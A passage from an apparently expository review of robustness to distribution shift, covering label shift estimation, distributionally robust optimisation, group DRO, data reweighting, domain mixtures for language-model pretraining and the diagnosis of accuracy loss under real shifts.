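Suppose it flags 34% of new patients. Then p = (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.2, so 20% are ill. Counting the flagged patients would have given 34%.

With more labels, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the proportion of labelled examples that have label j and that the classifier assigns to i. Let μ list the proportion of new inputs that the classifier assigns to each label, and let w list the ratio of each label's new share to its old share. Then C·w = μ, so w = C⁻¹·μ. If 5% of the training patients were ill and 20% of the new patients are, w is 4 for "ill" and 0.84 for "healthy". Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had described a version of this estimator in 1966.

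The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but the matrix must have an inverse. With two labels, the matrix has no inverse if the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often, because the formula then divides by zero. With more labels, it also has no inverse if the classifier never predicts one of them, which can happen when a label is rare. The same is true if the predictions for patients with one disease have the same distribution as those for an equal mix of patients with two others. A rise in the first disease then looks the same as a rise split equally between the other two. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its final answers, or merging the labels it can't distinguish.

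A matrix that is close to having no inverse gives poor estimates. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the 34% is 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 2.1 points for the share of ill patients. If the classifier flagged 50% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the formula would divide by 0.05 and the standard error would be about 32 points.

For a given classifier, Lipton and colleagues' error bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the input. Four times as much data roughly halves the error.

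Once the user knows the new shares, correcting the model is easy. If its probabilities are accurate, the user multiplies each one by the ratio for its label and rescales them to add up to 1. In the influenza example, this raises the probability for a patient with a fever from 0.32 to 0.79. The user can also retrain the model with weighted examples, though Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that this may be problematic for large neural networks.

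### Using the classifier's confidence

A confusion matrix built from final answers counts a patient with a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the probabilities to find the label shares that best fit them. Garg and colleagues prove that it converges to the true shares if the soft confusion matrix, built from probabilities, has an inverse and the classifier is calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the patients with a predicted probability of 0.7 are ill. In their experiments, the squared error of maximum-likelihood estimation was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift.

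Neural networks usually need an extra calibration step. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that maximum likelihood with such a step outperformed the confusion-matrix methods without retraining. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, designed robust estimators and found that they coincide with maximum likelihood. However, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report consistently better estimates than maximum likelihood on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

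*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) compared the methods on Amazon reviews, varying the share of positive reviews in training samples of 5,000 and test samples of 500. When the share changed by 50 percentage points between training and test, simple counting was wrong by about 17 points on average, the confusion-matrix correction by 9 and maximum likelihood by 2 to 3. The confusion-matrix correction sometimes failed badly, mostly when one label made up 2% of the training data. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, its formula divided by a number below 0.05.

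### Training for the worst label shares

Estimating the label distribution requires inputs from each place where the model will be used, and the model must then be corrected separately for each place. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) wanted a single model that needs neither. One of their examples is a camera in a self-driving car, which records a different mix of vehicles and pedestrians as the car crosses a city.

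ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has an average error of about 24% on ImageNet, but its error in some classes is about 80%, so a shift towards those classes could raise the average a lot. Balancing the classes in the training data wouldn't solve this, because error has little to do with how often a class appears. The three hardest classes (cassette players, water jugs and a type of swimsuit) appear equally often in training.

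Their ambiguity set is a KL ball of radius r around the training shares:

> minimise over θ: the maximum, over all q with KL(q, p) ≤ r, of q(1)·R₁(θ) + … + q(L)·R_L(θ)

Here p stands for the training shares. The algorithm alternates between improving the network and updating the adversary's shares. To improve the network, it draws an ordinary batch of images and multiplies each image's loss by q(y)/p(y). On average this gives the same gradient as drawing images in the adversary's proportions, and it avoids that sampling, which is awkward with large data sets.

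For the adversary, the obvious approach is to increase the shares of labels with high losses and then move q back to the nearest point in the ball. With 1,000 classes, this projection took more than a minute, which adds up to about 70 days over 100,000 training steps. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a penalty that is zero inside the ball and grows with the excess divergence outside. They prove that a large enough penalty leads to the same worst case as the hard limit. They also use the KL divergence to limit how far q can move in one step, and this choice gives a formula for the update. Inside the ball, it is

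> new q(y) is proportional to q(y)·exp(η·R_y)

and outside, with their settings,

> new q(y) is proportional to √(q(y)·p(y))·exp(η·R_y)

where η is the step size. The square root pulls the shares back towards those in training. Suppose three equally common labels have losses of 1, 2 and 4, which stay the same for simplicity. With η = 0.1 and a radius of 0.06, the first four updates are:

| Update | Shares of the three labels | KL divergence from training |
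|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 29%, 32%, 39% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25%, 30%, 45% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 21%, 28%, 51% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 23%, 29%, 48% | 0.05 |

The third update moves outside the ball, so the fourth uses the second formula and moves back inside. In real training, each R_y is noisy because it is estimated from a small batch, and the exponential magnifies the noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap the losses at 2 in this step and keep every share away from zero.

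### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues tested each model by searching for the label shares, within a given KL divergence, that gave the highest error on validation images. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times with each method. Their method reduced this worst-case error by a little over 2.5 percentage points compared with ERM. The best radius was 0.1. Smaller radii helped less, and larger ones made training unstable. A radius of 0.1 allows the adversary to double the shares of about 190 of 1,000 equally common classes, but it would exclude the influenza epidemic, which has a KL divergence of 0.32.

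They also compared three alternatives, all of which did worse than their method:

- ERM with balanced classes.
- Worst-class training with no limit on the shares. The adversary either adapted so slowly that the result resembled ERM, or so fast that training failed.
- Training with fixed weights, taken from the worst-case shares for the ERM model. This did much worse on easy classes, perhaps because the network had to fit hard images too early.

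On CIFAR-100, their method again improved on ERM at every level of shift. Unlimited worst-class training, which is designed for the most severe shifts, caught up with their method there.

The improvement on ImageNet is modest for a model with error rates of about 80% in some classes. The worst-case error fell by about 8 points on the training images, so most of the gain didn't carry over to new images. The ambiguity set was easy to specify, but it gave the network no more information about what a water jug looks like. Zhang and colleagues also found that the radius used in training didn't match the amount of shift the model could withstand, even on the training images.

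Other researchers have used worst-class objectives in different settings. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, added a worst-class objective to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 74% for the best class and 23% for the worst. Their method raised the worst to 32%. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) deals with data in which some classes have few examples. According to the paper, the usual importance weights lead to poor decision boundaries and damage features, so it replaces them with a new loss function. Its worst-class accuracy was comparable to or better than that of other methods.

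### What worst-case protection costs

Suppose a second classifier flags only 40% of ill patients, but also only 2% of healthy ones. The table compares its error with that of the first classifier, which flags 90% and 20%:

| Share of patients who are ill | Error of first classifier | Error of second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (training data) | 19.5% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| 30% | 17.0% | 19.4% |
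| 60% | 14.0% | 36.8% |

If any share is possible, DRO selects the first classifier, because its error never exceeds 20%, while the second's can reach 60%. If the share stays at 5%, the first classifier makes four times as many errors as necessary. With a KL ball of radius 0.14, the share can rise only to 20%, so DRO selects the second classifier. A user with enough unlabelled X-rays could estimate the share and pick the better classifier in every row. Worst-case training therefore makes most sense when those X-rays aren't available in time, or when one model has to serve many places.

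A noisy estimate can also make a model worse by prompting a correction when nothing has changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first and correcting only if one is likely. If label shares drift gradually, the user must also decide how much past data to use, because older data reduce sampling error but may be out of date. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses data that arrive continuously and notes that researchers have mostly tested earlier methods on fairly small data sets.

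Some options lie between a single estimate and the full worst case. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) calculate all the label ratios that are consistent with the sampling error in both the confusion matrix and the new predictions. Suppose the classifier flags between 85% and 95% of the ill, between 15% and 25% of the healthy, and between 31% and 37% of new patients. The share of new patients who are ill must then be between 9% and 31%. DRO could use this range as its ambiguity set. Ignoring the uncertainty is risky with small samples. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, prediction sets that ignored it contained the right label less often than the intended 90% of the time.

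*DirMixE* (2024) instead trains for good performance across many label distributions, including ones with very different degrees of imbalance. This avoids optimising only for the worst one, but it requires choosing how likely each distribution is, which DRO was meant to make unnecessary.

All these methods use the knowledge that only the label proportions change. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) compares an approach that uses the structure of the shift with a generic worst-case ball, for both covariate shift and label shift. As the shift grows, the ball must become very large to contain the test distribution, and its solutions become increasingly conservative.

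### When labels cause inputs

Label shift is most plausible when the label causes the input. A disease causes symptoms, so it can become more common without its symptoms changing. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many classifiers predict a cause from its effects. If the input causes the label instead, covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same, is more plausible.

Two data sets of the same images can differ in this respect. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, ask whether editing an image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so the disease behind the label causes the image. If a dermatologist assigned the label by looking at the photograph, editing the photograph could change the label, so the image causes the label.

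The right causal direction doesn't guarantee label shift, because the way a disease appears can also change. Castro and colleagues say that correcting for this requires strong assumptions about the change. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of tumours that look different across scanners or demographic groups. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed at the same time as the virus, the treatments and the ages of those infected.

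Such a change can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose 5% of patients are ill, as in training, but a new scanner raises the proportion of healthy patients that the classifier flags from 20% to 31%. The classifier then flags 34% of all patients, as in the earlier example, so the formula again gives a share of 20%, four times the truth. The result would look suspicious only if the classifier flagged less than 20% or more than 90% of patients, which would put the estimated share below 0% or above 100%.

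Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for label shift in such a case may drastically worsen a model's calibration. They therefore examine the images as well as the predictions. They estimate the new label shares, resample the old images to match them, and compare the features of the resampled images with those of the new ones. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to the labels; if it remains, they conclude that the images have changed too. Tests on predictions alone often miss such changes. With 250 mammography exams, a test on the classifier's outputs detected a change of scanner 25% of the time, while tests on features from trained networks detected it at least 80% of the time.

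### Relaxed label shift

*RLSbench* measures what happens when the label shift assumption holds only roughly. Its setting, relaxed label shift, allows any change in the label shares and a limited change in P(X|Y). Garg and colleagues took 14 data sets whose inputs change in realistic ways, for instance because the images come from different hospitals or the patient records from different years. They then changed the label shares artificially to create 560 pairs of training and test distributions.

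They tested 13 popular methods that adapt a model to unlabelled data from the new distribution. These methods often helped when the label shares stayed similar, but under severe label shift nearly all of them did worse than a model without adaptation. Adding two simple corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the shares stayed the same. The first correction resamples the data during training so that each label is equally common, using the model's own predictions as labels for the new data. The second estimates the new label shares and adjusts the final predictions to match.

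So label-shift estimates can be useful even when P(X|Y) changes somewhat. But a gap remained between these results and those with the true label shares, and how well the estimates worked depended on how P(X|Y) had changed. González and colleagues got less encouraging results when they simulated several kinds of shift with the Amazon reviews. Many methods that worked well under label shift failed under other kinds, and no method worked under all of them.

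Applying the assumption within groups makes it weaker but keeps it simple. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the frequency of a disease to change differently in each age group, but assumes that patients of the same age with the same disease have the same symptoms as before. A change in the patients' ages can then alter the overall mix of symptoms without biasing the estimates. With two labels and ten age groups, there are ten unknown numbers instead of one, and each group needs enough new patients for its own estimate.

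## How far does robustness to known or hidden groups reach?

Under label shift, only the shares of the labels change. Under subpopulation shift, the shares of any groups in the data can change, such as hospitals, accents or combinations of an object and its background, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. This covers many more changes that occur in practice, and the ambiguity set stays simple because a list of groups replaces the distance and the radius. But the groups must already be in the training data, and someone has to name them or at least say how small they can be.

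### Group DRO

Group DRO uses an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the named groups. As in worst-class training, where the groups are the labels, the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. With m groups, and R_g(θ) for the average loss in group g, the problem becomes

> minimise over θ: the largest of R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used group DRO against spurious correlations, where a feature accompanies a label in most training examples but has nothing to do with its meaning. They built the Waterbirds data set by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, list its training groups as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds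 on land. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right but every waterbird on land wrong.

A KL ball with a radius of at least 4.45 contains the population made up only of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. It also contains the population made up of any other 56 training images, including the 56 with the highest loss. Group DRO's ambiguity set contains the first population but not the others, because the adversary can choose only four weights, one for each group.

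Each training step in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues has four parts:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss on the example), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights of all groups so that they add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

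Groups with high losses gradually gain weight. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's and η is 0.01, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 2.7 for every 100 examples drawn from each. An earlier algorithm instead picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their algorithm converges for convex losses, and its running time is within 5% of ordinary training's.

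### Worst-group accuracy needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues also ran tests on two existing data sets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions in the training data, so the difficult groups are those where this pattern fails.

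The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. "Full training" means training until the network fits the training data almost perfectly. The tuned versions use a stopping point and a penalty on large parameters chosen by validation accuracy. "Equal weights" means drawing from every group equally often.

| Data set | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, tuned | Equal weights, tuned | Group DRO, tuned |
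|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

After full training, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI, though it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. It helped so little on the first two because a large network can fit every training example. The ERM networks had a training accuracy of at least 99.9% even in their worst group, so the adversary had no group with a high loss to emphasise. The errors on blond men in CelebA appeared only on new photographs, which the training loss does not measure.

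A strong penalty on large parameters changes this because the network can no longer fit every training example. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty to 10,000 times its usual value. ERM then fit the smallest groups poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% in training and 21.3% on test images, while group DRO kept 97.5% in training and reached 84.6% on test images. The penalty alone made ERM much worse, and group DRO alone did little on two of the three data sets. Stopping early had a similar effect to the penalty, and on MultiNLI only early stopping helped.

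Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the penalised Waterbirds network, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

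The main result has held up, though the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Chiu and Ma trained their own networks and found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 70.5% to 86.6% on CelebA. These gains of 13 and 16 points are smaller than the 28 and 41 that Sagawa and colleagues found, because Chiu and Ma's ERM networks were better.

### When the weights make no difference

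Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, formalised the observation about full training as a theorem covering any method that gives each training example a weight, possibly a new one at every step, and reduces the weighted loss. Group DRO and DRO with a KL ball around the sample are both such methods.

A small linear model with squared error shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it has three parameters and two training examples, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and both labels are 3. If training starts from zero, every gradient step adds a multiple of each input to the parameters, so they always have the form (s, t, s + t). The only parameters of this form that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2). Giving the second example ten times the weight changes the path training takes, but it still ends at (1, 1, 2). The parameters (3,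 3, 0) also fit both examples and might predict better for some group, but training from zero does not reach them under any choice of weights.

The same argument works for any linear model with more parameters than examples, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others, the learning rate is small and the example weights settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues checked it on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all produced the same parameters. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin on the training data, which also does not depend on the example weights.

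Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training, so a version of the result extends to them. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit. For squared error, if the penalised model's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most a multiple of √ε. In the test with six digits, all three methods reached the same parameters under a weak penalty but different ones when the penalty was a hundred times stronger.

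This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found, but the theorem doesn't show that the result holds for the networks people use. Zhai and colleagues say the theorem's two main assumptions are that the network is linear or extremely wide and that training never stops early. *Contextures* (2025), a later work on representation learning, restates the result under similar conditions, assuming more parameters than examples and a training loss that goes to zero. The theorem doesn't cover a model that cannot fit its training data.

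Since the final model depends on the data and the starting point, Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more examples or starting from a network trained on a larger data set. Another option is to change the loss function. For linear classifiers, a loss that falls more slowly than the logistic loss at large margins makes the final model depend on the weights given to the training examples.

### Groups nobody has labelled

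The data often do not record the groups, for instance because of privacy rules. A user may still be willing to assume that every group that matters makes up at least a share α of the data. Restricting the population to one such group multiplies the weight of any example by at most 1/α, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the average loss over the worst share α of the examples. This worst-case average is the conditional value at risk from the four-cost example, and minimising it minimises an upper bound on the loss of every such group.

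Hashimoto and co-authors applied this idea to fairness in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), using a chi-squared ball, which contains every group with a share of at least α if its radius is 1/α − 1. They were concerned with systems that learn repeatedly from their own users. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), Słowik and Bottou describe how people with minority accents can get poor results from a voice assistant, use it less and so provide less data for the next version. Suppose these people start as 20% of users, and 80% of them stay each month, compared with 95% of the others. After a year they make up only 3% of users, and ERM gives them correspondingly little weight. A worst-fraction objective counters this, but only while the group's share is at least α.

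The objective is also cautious in an unhelpful way, because the adversary picks individual examples with high losses, whether or not they have anything else in common. These include mislabelled examples, a problem DORO is designed to correct. Even correct labels can cause trouble if they are partly random. Suppose 80% of patients are type A. A quarter of them have outcomes that no model could predict, with a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0. The other 20% of patients are type B, each with a loss of 0.6. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists entirely of the type A patients with unpredictable outcomes. If the loss on type B falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the objective stays at 1.

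Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, avoid this by allowing only the inputs to shift. They average the loss over the possible labels for each input, then take the worst share α of the inputs. The average loss is 0.25 for type A, so the worst fifth is now type B, and the objective falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the model improves on type B.

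Most inputs occur only once in the data, with a single label, so their expected loss cannot be estimated by averaging. Sometimes several annotators can label the same input. When this is not possible, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes gradually between similar inputs, and they prevent the adversary from giving similar inputs very different weights. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows, although they report low worst-case losses even in high dimensions. For X-rays or speech, the assumption also brings back the problem of deciding which inputs are similar.

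The method also requires P(Y|X) to be the same in every group. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income also matters but is missing from the data, the same crime can mean a different risk in different groups. They extend the method to such cases, but the bound becomes looser as the missing variable matters more.

Other researchers first guess the groups, often from a model's errors, and then train as if the guesses were labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares four methods that don't use full group labels. Their worst-group accuracy ranges from 84% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 82% to 90% on CelebA, while group DRO with the true labels reaches 90.6% and 89.3%. Missing group labels can therefore make surprisingly little difference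 on these benchmarks, each of which has a single misleading feature (background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA). Some such methods still need a small validation set with group labels.

### Is it just reweighting the data?

In the table above, sampling equally from every group came within a few points of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Słowik and Bottou show that the two approaches are closely related in general. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss is θ² for group A and (θ − 1)² for group B, which makes up 10% of the data.

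| Training | θ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO, noise adds 0.5 to B's loss | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

ERM would give the second row if B made up half of the data, and the third if B made up three quarters. In general, if a small change to the parameters lowered every group's loss, it would lower the worst one too, so the model could not be a DRO solution. At a solution, some weighted sum of the groups' gradients must therefore be zero, which makes the model a stationary point of the average loss with those weights.

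If the losses are convex, every stationary point is a minimum, so DRO is equivalent to ERM on a reweighted data set. With neural networks, the stationary point may be a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives 1.0. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, expect such cases to be rare in large networks, because the loss in the regions that training reaches is mostly flat or curves upwards. They add that a definitive statement needs more evidence.

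DRO still has a purpose despite the equivalence, because the right weights are unknown until someone solves the DRO problem. Equal weights are only a guess, and on MultiNLI they gave lower worst-group accuracy than ERM.

Słowik and Bottou make the stronger claim that no DRO model can have a lower loss on a group than the best model for that group alone. In the example, noise keeps B's loss at 0.5 or more for every θ. If that loss is unacceptable, the remedy is better data or a different kind of model, and they see "no point using DRO" until one of these is in place.

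The claim holds if both models come from the same class and "best" means the lowest expected loss on the group's true distribution. It does not hold for a model trained only on the group's few examples, because adding data from other groups can produce a better model. Słowik and Bottou therefore suggest estimating the limit by training on the group's data together with the other data, and tuning the weight given to the other data.

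Their test also needs groups that contain more than one label. In Waterbirds, a model fitted only to waterbirds on land can always predict "waterbird" and be right, so every group passes easily. The test is more informative for accents or hospitals. Even there, passing is not enough, because there may be no single model that does well on all the groups. Without noise, a separate model for each group in the example can reach zero loss, but the lowest worst-case loss a single model can reach across both groups is 0.25.

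In the third row, noise in B that no model can remove has more than doubled the loss on A. Słowik and Bottou recommend subtracting each group's best attainable loss before comparing the groups, which is the same as minimising the largest regret. This brings θ back to 0.5. The user must then decide which differences between groups are acceptable, because mathematics cannot determine this. In their illustration with a linear classifier, DRO raised the minority's accuracy from 58% to 82% and lowered the majority's from 97% to 83%.

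### Text domains and annotators

Group DRO suits language models because their training text comes from named sources. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used it to choose the proportions of Wikipedia, books, web pages and other kinds of text in pretraining data. They trained a small model of 280 million parameters with group DRO and recorded the weight that group DRO gave each domain. They then trained a model of 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way on data sampled in those proportions. Some text is harder to predict than other text, so the objective compares the small model's loss in each domain with that of a reference model. Słowik and Bottou recommend the same kind of correction.

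On The Pile, a large public collection of text, the resulting model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average across a set of tasks than one trained with the default proportions. It reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its predictions improved in every domain, including those given less weight. DoReMi uses DRO to find a data set, much as the equivalence suggests. Zhai and colleagues' theorem is less of an obstacle here, since a model that sees most of its text only once does not fit it perfectly.

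These are gains in average accuracy and speed, and they don't show that the model withstands a shift to its worst domain. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), noisy losses can also make the domain weights oscillate during training, and finding a stable mixture may require processing a large part of the corpus, which takes a prohibitive amount of compute. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines DRO with robust statistics to reduce a similar instability that arises when one model learns from several others.

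After pretraining, developers usually train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies a logistic loss to a margin, which measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does. Groups of annotators may want different things, so Ramesh and co-authors combined this kind of training with group DRO in 2024.

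*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets the adversary change the groups' shares, alter the numerical representation of each prompt, and flip up to a fraction ρ of the preferences. Flipping a preference with margin m adds exactly m to the loss, so the worst case adds ρ·m whenever m is positive. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 if 1% of preferences can flip and 2.9 if 5% can. If 50% can flip, the lowest point is at zero and the model learns no preference, as with the adversary that could reverse labels.

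Group weights are designed for changes in group shares, but in Jian and Yang's experiments they made almost no difference on their own when those shares changed. The experiments varied the shares of six groups and measured worst-group accuracy in predicting preferences. For a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy was 76.2% with DPO, 76.8% with group weights alone, 80.4% with altered prompts alone and 81.7% with all three parts of the method. For a model with a billion parameters, it was 83.4% with either DPO or group weights alone. However, a clustering algorithm formed the groups, and reward models supplied the preferences. Group weights might help more with real groups of annotators who disagree with one another.

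### Changes inside a group

Group DRO assumes that each group will look the same in deployment as it did in training. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA using a training set in which no blond men wore glasses and a test set in which all of them did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard version of the dataset. The group's name and label hadn't changed, but no mixture of the training groups contained enough blond men with glasses.

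Adversarial changes break the assumption too. On Waterbirds, Chiu and Ma let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.2% to 17.8%. Combining group DRO with adversarial training raised the accuracy under attack to 64.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues point out that many real shifts fit named groups, including differences between laboratory batches and between patient populations. But a new scanner fits only if the training data already include images from that scanner, or from a mixture of others that resembles it. Krueger and co-authors extend the approach to allow negative weights, so that one group can count for, say, 120% and another for minus 20%. This covers distributions somewhat beyond the observed mixtures, in directions that the existing groups define.

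Jo and colleagues instead surround each group with a small Wasserstein ball. They measure distance between the features that the network computes just before its final answer, not between pixels, and give smaller groups larger balls because a small sample represents its group less accurately. Worst-group accuracy for the men with glasses rose to 72.1%, which is 12 points above group DRO but 18 points below the same method's result when the group does not change.

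## Do the worst cases resemble the shifts that occur in real data?

DRO optimises a model for the worst distribution in its ambiguity set. The data the model is later used on may come from a very different distribution, even one within the set, on which another model might do much better.

A simulation by Li and colleagues shows how much the resemblance matters. A shop orders two products before it knows the demand. Running out of the second product costs more, so a shop using DRO orders extra stock of it. The researchers raised average demand, mainly for one product or mainly for the other, and varied the radius (the size of shift that DRO allows for) from a third of the true shift to four times its size. When demand rose mainly for the second product, DRO could beat ERM. When it rose mainly for the first, DRO helped slightly at best, and it did worse than ERM when the radius was far above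 the true shift.

In another test, demand rose across a network of ten shops. DRO generally lowered costs when it was set up for a smaller rise than the one that occurred. When it was set up for a larger rise and early orders were cheap, it led to so much stock being ordered that it did substantially worse than ERM. Li and colleagues add that real shifts are often not in the worst-case direction.

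### A benchmark of real shifts

The most extensive evidence comes from tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts such as a person's age, education and occupation. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released WhyShift, a benchmark of real shifts in such data. An enlarged version of the study followed in August 2025 and became a 2026 article in *Management Science*, with Wang as first author. It covers 8 data sets, 45 methods, 90,000 configurations of those methods, and 172 pairs of source and target, where the source is the place or period that supplies the training data and the target is where the model has to work.

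In this larger study, Liu and colleagues found that conditional shifts were the most common. Robust methods, including DRO, did no better than ordinary ones, and their results varied widely between kinds of shift. The class of model (a neural network or a set of decision trees, for example) and how it was tuned mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy into two parts

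The first of these findings depends on a method for working out how much of a loss each kind of shift causes. It comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The basic idea is to hold the inputs fixed and compare the model's error under the old and new P(Y|X). This only makes sense for inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution of inputs:

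> s(x) is proportional to p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and the target. The shared frequency is high only where both are high. The method goes from source to target in three steps. It changes the input distribution from the source's to the shared one, replaces the source's P(Y|X) with the target's, and then changes the input distribution from the shared one to the target's. The middle step measures the effect of conditional shift, and the other two measure the effect of the change in inputs.

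Suppose 80% of people in the source are young, compared with 20% in the target. A model's error in the source is 10% for the young and 20% for older people. In the target, these errors are 15% and 30%. The formula gives a shared distribution that is half young and half older:

| Inputs | P(Y\|X) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source (80% young) | Source | 12% |
| Shared (50% young) | Source | 15% |
| Shared (50% young) | Target | 22.5% |
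| Target (20% young) | Target | 27% |

The error rises by 15 points, of which conditional shift accounts for 7.5, or 50%. That share depends on which inputs the comparison uses. The same change in P(Y|X) would add 6 points with the source's inputs and 9 with the target's, so its share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little under other definitions of the shared distribution, but the percentages are only approximate.

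With real data, p(x) and q(x) are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether an input comes from the source or the target. If the two samples are the same size, each source example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from the source. In the example, an older person in the source data gets four times the weight of a young one, which turns the 80:20 split into an even one. The method needs some labelled examples from the target, but fewer than training a new model would.

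The remedy depends on which part is larger. Reweighting the training data may help if the target has more of the inputs that the model already found hard, but if the target has inputs that were rare or absent in training, the user needs examples of them. If the conditional part is large, the user may need to collect new labels or record more facts about each person. For instance, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. Namkoong attributes the drop to education, which affects employment but was not an input to the model.

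### How common is conditional shift?

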